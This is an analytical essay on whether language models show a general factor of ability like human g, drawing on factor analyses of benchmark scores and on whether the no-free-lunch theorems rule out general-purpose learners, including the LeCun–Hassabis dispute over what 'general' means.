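In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this positive correlation among all the tests the positive manifold. The average correlation in human samples is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Because scores correlate this strongly, a single variable, called the general factor or g, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

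Human intelligence has both a general factor, known as g, and many dimensions. The evidence for g is robust. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that independently assembled sets of tests yield versions of g that correlate with one another above 0.95, and that g predicts school results, job performance and health. But g leaves about half of the variation in test scores unexplained. The standard scheme, which the psychologist John Carroll drew up from a survey of earlier studies, places broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems and acquired knowledge, below g, and narrower skills below those.

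Researchers have also reported general factors in mice, orangutans, dogs and deer. Each of these factors ranks animals within one species, so none of them answers Kelly's challenge to rank a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla. Suppose that the squirrels with the best memories are also the best at solving puzzles, and that the same is true of apes, but that squirrels on average remember more and apes solve more puzzles. Each species would have a strong general factor, but neither factor would help anyone rank squirrels against apes. To meet Kelly's challenge, researchers would need tests that are fair to every species, and the species that did best on one test would also have to do best on the others. Krakauer cites *The evolution of general intelligence*, a 2017 review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik that extended the debate over the meaning of general factors to many species.

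### How correlated tests produce one large component

To look for a general factor, researchers make a table with a row for each person or model and a column for each test. They rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance equal to the number of tests. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from row to row, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance divided by the total is the share of the variation it explains.

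Suppose there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, where r is zero or more. No test stands out, so each can have the same weight, 1/√K. The variance of the weighted sum is then 1/K times the sum of all the entries in the table of correlations. That table has K entries of 1, because each test correlates perfectly with itself, and K(K − 1) entries of r. The variance is therefore 1 + (K − 1)r, and the share is

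(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

| Correlation between tests | Share with 5 tests | Share with 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52.5% |
| 0.71 | 77% | 72% |
| 0.82 | 86% | 83% |

For the same correlation between tests, a single dimension accounts for a larger share of the variation in scores when there are fewer tests. A figure of 45% for humans from a long battery and 60% for language models from five tests could therefore reflect nearly the same correlation.

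Small samples also inflate the first component's share of the variance, because unrelated scores from only a few models will correlate somewhat by chance. Researchers check for this by shuffling each test's scores separately among the models, which destroys any real correlation, and repeating the analysis thousands of times. When Krakauer did this with 19 models and five tests, the first component explained more than 41% of the variance in 5% of shuffles. With seven models, it explained more than 58% equally often.

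Factor analysis, which is closely related to principal component analysis, separates the variation in scores that tests share from the variation specific to each test, including measurement error. Some studies report a factor's percentage of the shared variation alone, which cannot be compared with a percentage of the total variation.

### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and concluded that the models' abilities are "not monolithic". Three factors together explained 82% of the variation in scores. They labelled these comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which means predicting the next word of ordinary text. They also found some evidence of a trade-off, since models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning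 (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50).

This result supports Kelly less than it seems to. Correlations between the three factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in Carroll's scheme. The statistical fit was also poor, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few language models.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample: 591 models, which remained after they took 3,862 from a public repository and removed those too similar to others. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively with each other, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. They had predicted four groups of abilities from theories of human intelligence, but below the general factor they found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

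Both figures are higher than the human ones, and Ilić and Gignac suggested some reasons. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less noise, and noise lowers correlations. On the six shortest tests the average correlation was only 0.63, though that is still above the usual human level. The tests were also less varied than a good human battery, and none measured spatial ability. Three of the twelve were collections of knowledge questions that correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test.

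Later studies have mostly found a single factor too. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, found that one component explained 75% of the variation across eight tasks in Danish, from citizenship questions to summarising the news. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found the same percentage for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and their check against chance supported only one factor. They took this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

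### How much of the factor is model size?

A large model usually beats a small one at everything, so a general factor might be little more than a measure of size. Kearns (2025) argues roughly this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. The thesis analyzed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles ranging from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and models' scores on it rose with their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Kearns called this factor an illusory proxy for scale.

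Kearns's thesis contains evidence that model size explains only part of the positive manifold, the tendency of models that do well on one task to do well on others. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores on each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of equal size therefore still tend to be good or bad at many tasks together, about as consistently as people are.

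Kearns's preferred model, which includes size, replaces the dominant factor with three that account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. A version without size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so including size is not what breaks up the factor. In that version, ability raises scores along an S-shaped curve, as it must when scores cannot fall below the level of guessing or rise above 100%. The three factors can still overlap a good deal, because these models allow factors to correlate. The number of factors therefore depends partly on choices the researcher makes before seeing any results.

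### Krakauer's rise and fall of G

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the general factor has changed as companies have changed how they build models. The study covers 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores are missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science). Across these 19 models, the first component explained 90% of the variation.

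Progress over time inflates this figure. Newer models do better on nearly every test, so any two tests will correlate in a sample that spans several years, even if they measure unrelated skills. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only how far each model fell above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. Models that were above the line on one benchmark still tended to be above it on the others. All ten pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.71 on average, and the first component explained 77% of the remaining variation.

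Krakauer then looked at models released around the same time, among which the time trend matters less. On the five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Among the newest models, released from September 2024 onwards, it explained only 64%, but on four benchmarks, excluding GPQA Diamond. Krakauer suggests that companies first took the same approach, training ever larger networks on more text, and then diverged as some added long chains of reasoning, tools or specialised training in code.

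That is plausible, but the 64% figure gives it almost no support, because the newest group has only four models. If four models had unrelated, normally distributed scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variation on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the shuffling check cannot be applied to this group and that the apparent second dimension is only suggestive. The fall from 92% to 77% is better evidence, since both figures pass the check against chance, but each comes from only seven models. Higher scores may also explain the fall. The average rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models approach full marks on a test, the differences between them shrink and become noisier, which weakens correlations.

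Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the 19 models' scores and found two clusters in what remained. Competition mathematics correlates with difficult science (0.59), and primary-school arithmetic correlates with programming (0.53). Correlations between the clusters are strongly negative, reaching −0.80 between arithmetic and science, and general knowledge belongs to neither cluster. Krakauer infers that, apart from the general component, capabilities trade off against one another, and compares the result to Marvin Minsky's society of mind, an idea Kelly borrowed from.

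The negative correlations are mostly a product of the method. The general component here weights the five tests about equally, so subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for every model. If one remainder is high, the others must be low on average. When five remainders have equal variance and sum to zero, their average correlation has to be −1/4, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. With only the time trend removed, arithmetic and science still correlate at 0.47, so models that are better at one are usually better at the other. The negative correlations therefore don't show that a company has to sacrifice arithmetic to get better science.

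### One score or eighteen

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one "general capability" scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This allows comparisons between models so far apart in time that no single test suits both. The case for a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that these correlations are higher when the sample includes models with a wide range of release dates.

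A single dimension accounts for less of the variance when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed benchmarks that included video, computer use and games, and found that the first component accounted for about half of the variance. The greater number of tests cannot explain much of the difference from Krakauer's 90%, because even 40 tests that correlated with one another at 0.82 would give a share of 82%. The correlations must be weaker, though filling in many missing scores may also have contributed to the difference.

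The second component in that analysis barely exceeded what chance would produce, but it was interpretable. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the bottom five were all OpenAI models.

In a 2026 Nature paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (the ADeLe Team) reject using factor analysis to count abilities, because it detects only abilities on which the models in a sample differ. If every model can spell, or none can, spelling produces no factor. Psychologists can accept this limitation because human abilities have a stable structure, but AI companies release a new population of models every few months. The team thinks that changing populations and narrow sets of tests explain why one study finds three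 factors and another finds one.

Another approach is to choose the dimensions in advance. Zhou and colleagues defined 18 scales, including reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge, with written criteria for how much of each ability a question demands. They rated thousands of questions on these scales and drew up a profile for each of 15 models, showing how its success rate falls as the demand rises. They then predicted whether a model would answer a new question correctly by comparing its profile with the question's demands. The predictions can be scored by how often they give a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. On kinds of task that were not used to develop the method, the predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the model.

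This shows that a profile is useful, and it supports Kelly's view that one number leaves out a lot. But it does not show that models vary independently along 18 dimensions. The scales come from theories about what tasks require, and a model that scores high on one may well score high on most of the others. The ADeLe Team also calls it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and are uneven. Both can be true if the claim about capabilities concerns differences between models. If all the models in a sample are good at law and bad at reading clocks, each is uneven, but they can still differ from one another along a single dimension.

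### A statistical factor or a cause?

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is a statistical regularity, the first component of a set of test scores. Psychological g would be a single mental capacity that causes the scores to correlate. Proposed candidates include Spearman's "mental energy", the speed at which the brain processes information, and a particular network of brain regions. The evidence for the statistical factor is overwhelming, but it does not establish what causes it.

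Godfrey Thomson explained in 1916 how a general factor could arise without a general ability. Suppose a mind consists of many small, independent elements, people differ in which ones they have, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about half their elements, and their scores will correlate at 0.5. By the formula above, five such tests have a first component that explains 60% of the variation, although only about one element in 32 affects all five tests and no element makes much difference by itself. Later theories reach a similar result in other ways. According to mutualism, abilities help one another grow during childhood, as when reading improves vocabulary. According to process overlap theory, different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes.

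Nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model trained on more or better text might improve at law, chemistry and programming together without having any general reasoning ability. Companies also try to raise their models' scores on all the benchmarks people watch, which could make those scores rise together.

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, describes two extremes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve models only by raising it. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Burnham regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and long computer tasks and its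 models did not also become outstanding at mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though it would not rule out good transfer between tasks.

Burnham suggests telling these worlds apart by finding an unusual test that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this with three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. Across ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, which fits the deep world. But scores on one of the three, a picture version of Raven's matrices in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. The two results support different conclusions, and ten models are too few to settle the matter.

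### Pinker on IQ and the pentathlon

Pinker accepts g as a measure of differences between people, which led the writer Sarah Constantin to challenge him in 2022. Aaronson relayed her argument in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* If g accounts for much of the variation in nearly every intelligence test, and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex, then it may be measuring something real and important. Constantin asked why it wouldn't then make sense to imagine much more of it than any human has had.

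Pinker replied that g is "completely irrelevant to AI". He described it as a statistical construct that summarises differences within the narrow range of human beings, and compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars or an athlete's pentathlon total. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems, and good swimmers are often good at fencing, but he argued that nobody could use these correlations to learn how engines or bodies work, or to design a "supervehicle". He added that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could beat anyone at some parts of an IQ test, such as remembering strings of digits.

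The digit example is a good argument against applying a human scale to machines. A person's score on a digit-memory test is informative because memory for digits correlates with other abilities in people, but in a simple program it correlates with nothing, so the score loses its meaning. Pinker is also right that finding a factor does not identify the mechanism that produced it, since Thomson's independent elements would produce one too. Test scores alone therefore cannot show whether a language model is a single mechanism or a collection of gadgets.

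But Pinker went too far when he said that g is one-dimensional only because a single component "can always be extracted" from correlated scores. A first component always exists, but it need not be large. With five unrelated tests it would explain 20% of the variance, and Krakauer found 77% even after removing the time trend. Pinker also said it makes no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3 or the Go program AlphaGo. It still makes little sense for AlphaGo, which can take only one of the tests. For a language model, a reasonable substitute for IQ is now its position on the factor found by comparing it with other language models.

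The pentathlon comparison is also awkward for Kelly's view that minds with many abilities cannot be ranked. A pentathlon has five different events, but its organisers still rank the athletes, using a somewhat arbitrary points system.

### What the factor means for ranking minds

A dominant factor does not give Kelly's opponents a single scale for all minds, even among language models. If two tests correlate at 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found, and scores follow a bell curve, two models will rank in opposite orders on the two tests about 24% of the time. (This is the angle whose cosine is 0.73, divided by 180 degrees.) Over a long list of tests, in most closely matched pairs, each model will win on at least one test. But if the two tests were unrelated, the order would reverse 50% of the time. A single overall score therefore predicts the winner much better than Kelly's picture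 of many separate dimensions would suggest, and it works best for the pairs that are furthest apart.

The factor also describes differences among models, so it can't be used to place a person, a squirrel or an octopus. Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and models have trouble with different parts of the same tests. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that are already empty. People mainly struggled to remember where they had looked. The models had a complete record of their moves, but several still scored near zero on the hardest picture version because they could not use that record. On Raven's matrices, people did much better with pictures than with an equivalent puzzle made of letters and symbols, while models generally did better with text.

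Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the versions of the tests that were hard for people were also hard for each model. The correlation was near zero or negative for eight of the ten models. For the other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it was about as high as the correlation between people. The human sample was small, with eleven participants in most of the tests, but the result illustrates the problem with the squirrels and apes. People may have one general factor and models another, and a ranking of both together could still depend on which tests the examiner picks, a possibility that none of the factor analyses rules out.

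The size of the general factor also does not show whether any model is general-purpose. Ilić and Gignac point out that people often use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a level of ability, usually the human level, whereas a general factor is a pattern of correlation that can exist at any level. Models that were bad at everything could still produce a very strong general factor if the ones that did slightly better on one test also did slightly better on the others. If every model tested were an identical copy of an assistant that could do any office job, there would be no general factor, because their scores would not differ.

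## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general-purpose learner?

The no-free-lunch theorems, results from the 1990s about all possible methods of learning and searching, rule out a learner that does well on every possible problem. They don't rule out one that does well on a wide range of the problems people actually have, because those are a small and unusually regular part of all possible problems. Some critics still think the theorems show that general-purpose AI is impossible. Much of the later argument, including a public quarrel between two leading AI researchers in December 2025, is about which of these two learners should be called "general".

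### What the theorems say

A learner is any method that takes examples with known answers and predicts the answers for new inputs. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves that all learners do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. According to the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, this result applies when the examples contain no errors, the score is the share of wrong answers, and only inputs outside the examples count, so a learner gets no credit for memorising.

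The result applies even to methods that look absurd. Engineers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back some examples and keeping the method that predicts them best. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method that predicts them worst. Averaged evenly over all problems, the two do equally well.

A case with three inputs shows why. Suppose a learner has to label three mushrooms as edible or not, and the examples show that the first two are edible. Of the eight possible labellings, only two fit the examples, one in which the third mushroom is edible and one in which it is not. Either guess about the third mushroom is right for one of these labellings and wrong for the other. The same is true whatever the first two labels are, so no way of using them to predict the third is right more than 50% of the time across all eight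 labellings.

The result changes if the labellings are not equally likely. Suppose "all three edible" is twice as likely as "only the first two". A learner that expects the third mushroom to match the others is right two times in three, and one that expects the opposite is right one time in three. The theorem is still true, but it describes an equally weighted average that doesn't apply here.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible answers, and the learner has seen the answers for *m* inputs, *k*<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> functions fit those examples. For any new input, each answer is correct in *k*<sup>*n*−*m*−1</sup> of those functions, or one in *k* of them. If all functions are equally likely, a learner that has seen a million examples is no more likely to be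 right about a new input than one that has seen none.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, in which a program tries options one at a time to find a good one. Suppose each of three stones may or may not have a coin under it, and the searcher can turn over two. Of the eight possible arrangements, the searcher fails only in the two where both of its stones have nothing under them. Every strategy therefore finds a coin in six of the eight. In general, for any two search algorithms *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>,

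Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *f* runs over every possible problem, *m* is the number of options the algorithm tries, and *d* is the list of values it finds. Averaged over all these problems, an algorithm that always climbs does no better than one that always descends, even when the aim is to find the highest point of a landscape. Any algorithm that beats random search on some problems does worse than random search on others, by enough to cancel the gain.

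Wolpert and Macready showed that a search algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the mix of problems it is used on, which is why many algorithms work well in practice. They did not conclude that search algorithms are useless. They measured effort only by the number of different options tried, not by time or computing power, so the theorems would apply even to an infinitely fast computer. An argument that relies on limited computing power is therefore separate from the theorems.

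*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes another version of the theorem, which does not use an average. For every learner, there is some problem on which it will probably do badly although another learner gets everything right. This version rules out a universal learner without assuming anything about which problems are common, but it does not show how often anyone will meet such a problem.

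### Most possible problems are noise

There are 2<sup>100</sup> possible black-and-white pictures ten pixels wide and ten high, and "all possible problems" includes every way of sorting them into "yes" and "no". One such problem is to pick out the pictures that contain a cross. In almost all the others, the answers look as if somebody had flipped a coin for each picture. No method can learn these problems from examples, because they contain no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them.

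Goldblum and colleagues made this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, which Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. Most strings of bits have no short program because there are too few short programs to go around. At most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself, and at most one in 2<sup>99</sup> has one at least a hundred bits shorter. A problem drawn uniformly at random from all possible problems will therefore almost certainly have answers that nobody can compress. Goldblum and colleagues proved that no learner of limited size can do much better than guessing on a large set of such answers.

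Real data usually have patterns that random data lack. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, on tables and images, then used the networks to compress the correct labels. Most of the labels took up much less space than random ones would need, even counting the size of the network.

For one learner to do well on many problems, the problems also have to be regular in similar ways. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by giving small networks designed for pictures tables of data on unrelated subjects, such as airline delays and web page clicks, with each column turned into a pixel. The networks still predicted well, although neighboring columns in a table have no spatial relation. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions leaned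 more strongly toward simple sequences. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings gave higher probabilities to simple, repetitive sequences. A preference for simplicity seems useful for tables, pictures and text.

A program can choose a suitable method for each problem, a task that critics could say still falls to engineers. The program and its methods together then form a single learner. Goldblum and colleagues considered a program that tests 100 million methods on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best. They calculated a more than 99% probability that the chosen method's error rate on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test.

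Drawing on these findings, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends building general-purpose learners from models that can represent almost any pattern but have a mild preference for simple ones. For example, a curve with many adjustable terms can fit almost any set of points, so it can also fit noise. Wilson penalised the more complicated terms more heavily, so that the curve used them only when the data required it. This method did at least as well as both a simple curve and an unpenalised flexible one, on small and large datasets and on simple and complicated patterns.

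The benefit of simplicity has a mathematical basis. Suppose a learner finds a rule that a program can describe in *K* bits, after seeing *n* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ error on the examples + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

With 100,000 examples and δ at 1%, a rule of 1,000 bits has a true error rate at most 6 percentage points above its rate on the examples. For a rule of 100,000 bits the margin is 59 points, which is useless because coin-flipping gets only half of all yes-or-no questions wrong. The formula doesn't depend on the number of adjustable parts in the model, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if the rule it learns is compressible. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because the formula doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the examples, and no short rule would have one if the labels were random. The guarantee covers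 only new cases from the same source as the examples.

Inputs, like answers, can be unevenly distributed. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that the number of examples a learner needs depends roughly on how many inputs are common, not on how many are possible. If people ask a system only a small share of all possible questions, the standard worst-case theorem doesn't apply, because its proof relies on evenly distributed inputs. A modified theorem for uneven inputs applies instead.

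### Simple compared with what?

Goldblum and colleagues concluded that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in decisions about how to build models. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity explains a lot, but they ask what justifies the preference for it. In their example, the inputs and answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. But taking the remainder when *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) is divided by 19 also fits the examples, and it sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and the same number of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible answers.

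Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the past success of simple rules does not get around the no-free-lunch theorems. Learning which rules tend to work is itself a learning problem, with past problems as the examples and the next problem as the new input, so the same counting argument applies. Evolution does not avoid the difficulty either. They imagine creatures with inborn responses to every input, which survive each day only if they respond correctly. If the first creatures were an even sample of all possible ones, the survivors of three days of tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

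Their own solution starts from a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts with a weighted mixture of all possible programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. As data arrive, programs that predicted well gain weight. A predictor's loss can be measured as the number of bits needed to record the data using its predictions. By this measure, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any 1,000-bit program by at most about 1,000 bits, however long the data continue.

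Solomonoff induction still depends on the programming language, the same problem that made Legg and Hutter's scale of intelligence arbitrary. To address this, Ebtekar and colleagues let the programs consult all the information the learner already has. A long text such as *Hamlet* then counts as simple for anyone who has a copy, because a short instruction can find it. They prove that another predictor can do much better than this version only if its program already contains extra information about the data. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but they see preliminary evidence that the best AI systems roughly approximate it.

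The philosopher David Hume described this lack of a logical guarantee in the eighteenth century. No number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. The problem affects narrow learners as much as broad ones. A program that learns only to detect bank fraud has to assume that future fraud will resemble past fraud in some way. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that specialised learning is possible and broad learning is not.

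### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, revived Kelly's claim about humans on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said general intelligence does not exist, because people use the term for human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He called our sense of being general "simply an illusion". For example, he said humans are bad at chess compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore the huge tree of possible moves. He also said robots still cannot do what any cat can.

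Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must in practice specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", and argued that a general system's architecture is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He said this was true of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and that human brains and AI foundation models (such as those behind chatbots) are approximate Turing machines. On chess, he thought it more remarkable that people evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

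LeCun replied in February 2026 with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They deny that they confused the two ideas, and argue that humans have neither kind of intelligence. In their view, people can't act intelligently in every computable environment, which is universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, or adapt to every computable task. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which the researchers consider far from obvious, brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

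Goldfeder and colleagues also distinguish two reasons people give for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and abstract thinking. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then treats humans as the model of it. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since it isn't very hard to write a program that plays much better.

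The chess example is a poor test of generality because it shows only that humans are not the best possible players. Carlsen learned the game well enough to beat nearly everyone, with a brain that can also learn languages and drive a car. A system can be competent at a wide range of tasks, as the AI Act requires, without being the best at any. Hassabis's examples of science and the 747 have a weakness too. Many specialists produced them over generations, so they are better evidence of what humans can do together than of how general one brain is.

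Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can learn only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to sort the ten-by-ten pictures. Storing an arbitrary one would take 2<sup>100</sup> bits, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is more memory than any brain or computer has. But almost all of those sortings are noise, so being unable to learn them doesn't make a learner narrow, just as a library isn't narrow because it leaves out the gibberish that makes up nearly all possible books. Their better evidence is that people handle some regular, useful problems badly, such as navigating by echo or drawing conclusions from data with thousands of variables. Humans are therefore not universal learners even among problems with a pattern.

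They also use the no-free-lunch theorem to reject definitions of AGI that cover literally everything computable. They explain the theorem in terms of energy, saying that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Wolpert and Macready did not prove this, since their theorems leave out computing resources. The energy argument is reasonable against a system that has to learn endless unrelated tasks separately, but it is much weaker against one that learns a few thousand tasks and can use the same knowledge of language or arithmetic in many of them. Whether such a system must still lose to specialists is a separate question.

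### Running any program is not the same as learning anything

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines relies on universal computation. Kelly had already rejected that argument in The Technium because real machines have limited time and memory. A person working through a program by hand at one step per second would need about 32 years for a billion steps, which a laptop can finish in about a second. Given enough time and paper, the person can compute anything the laptop can, but only the laptop is fast enough to land an aeroplane with the program.

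Kelly was right that theoretical equivalence does not establish practical ability. But it doesn't follow, as he went on to claim, that only equivalent physical materials can produce equivalent thinking. Two machines can run at different speeds and both be fast enough for a task. For example, a silicon chip doesn't need to match a brain's timing to translate a letter by a deadline.

The argument from universal computation also has a gap that neither Kelly nor Goldfeder and colleagues discuss. A computer that can run every program can't necessarily find the right one from examples, as a learner must. A home computer from the 1980s, given unlimited memory, could run any program, including one that translates Turkish, but somebody would have to supply the program.

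No learner that a computer can run can learn every computable pattern, even with unlimited time, memory and data. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument for this in 1963, which Ebtekar and colleagues use. For any program that predicts the next bit in a sequence, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program will be wrong every time, yet the sequence is computable because these instructions are themselves a program. A second learner that contained the first and reversed its predictions would always be right on this sequence. Letting the first program flip coins would not help much, because a sequence that always takes the bit the program is less likely to predict would limit it to 50% accuracy at best.

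Hassabis's claim about learning anything computable is therefore too strong if taken literally. Putnam's argument is also a firmer proof than Wolpert's that no universal learner exists, because it does not assume that all problems are equally likely. But the sequence that defeats a learner has to be made for that learner. Failing on it is like losing a guessing game to an opponent who has an exact copy of your brain, which would not show that you are bad at learning law or chemistry.

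*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. It rejects the argument that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, so computers can in principle do anything a brain does. If this is right, a plan to build AGI by simulating a brain would fail. It is less clear why this would stop a system that learns from data, since engineers don't start with a mathematical model of the brain when they train a language model.

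### How much of the dispute is about the word "general"?

The dispute is largely about the word "general", because the participants agree on most of the mathematics. Hassabis accepts that finite systems must specialise to some degree, and LeCun and his co-authors accept that people can learn "a wide range of incredible things". Whether the mathematical results rule out a general-purpose learner depends on what a speaker means by "general".

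| Meaning of "general" | What the mathematics shows |
|---|---|
| Does well on every possible problem from limited examples | Impossible |
| Learns every computable pattern, given unlimited time, memory and data | Impossible for any learner a computer can run |
| Runs any program, given unlimited time and memory | Possible, and ordinary computers come close |
| Does a wide range of distinct tasks competently | Nothing rules it out |

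Writers sometimes use "general-purpose" for the first meaning. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) concludes from the no-free-lunch theorem that there is "no completely general-purpose learning algorithm". This is correct, but without the word "completely" it would seem to rule out the kind of AI in the last row of the table.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives the most rigorous version of the critics' case. He argues that calling a system general has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success, and how much time, memory and data the system may use. If the set includes every problem, it includes some that no program can solve, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. If the set is smaller, the system is general only relative to that set. On this view, an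 unqualified claim that AGI exists is undefined rather than false.

This is a good reason to ask anyone who announces AGI which tasks they mean. But Majumdar says he isn't denying the value of broad competence, and many useful words are relative in the same way. A "general store" stocks what people in a particular town usually buy, and the name is still informative.

Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general. This matters most for a system that only just meets the standard. Replacing 1% of the tasks lowers the average success rate by at most one percentage point, so a system well above the standard will still meet it. Changing every task slightly could lower the rate more, because a system may fail on questions that look almost the same as ones it can answer.

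LeCun objected to the term AGI before the quarrel. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it "kind of a misnomer" and said that Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence". A year later, he and his co-authors proposed the name "superhuman adaptable intelligence" for a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they cannot do. This goal is more demanding than AGI as Hassabis defines it, and much broader than general-purpose AI under the AI Act.

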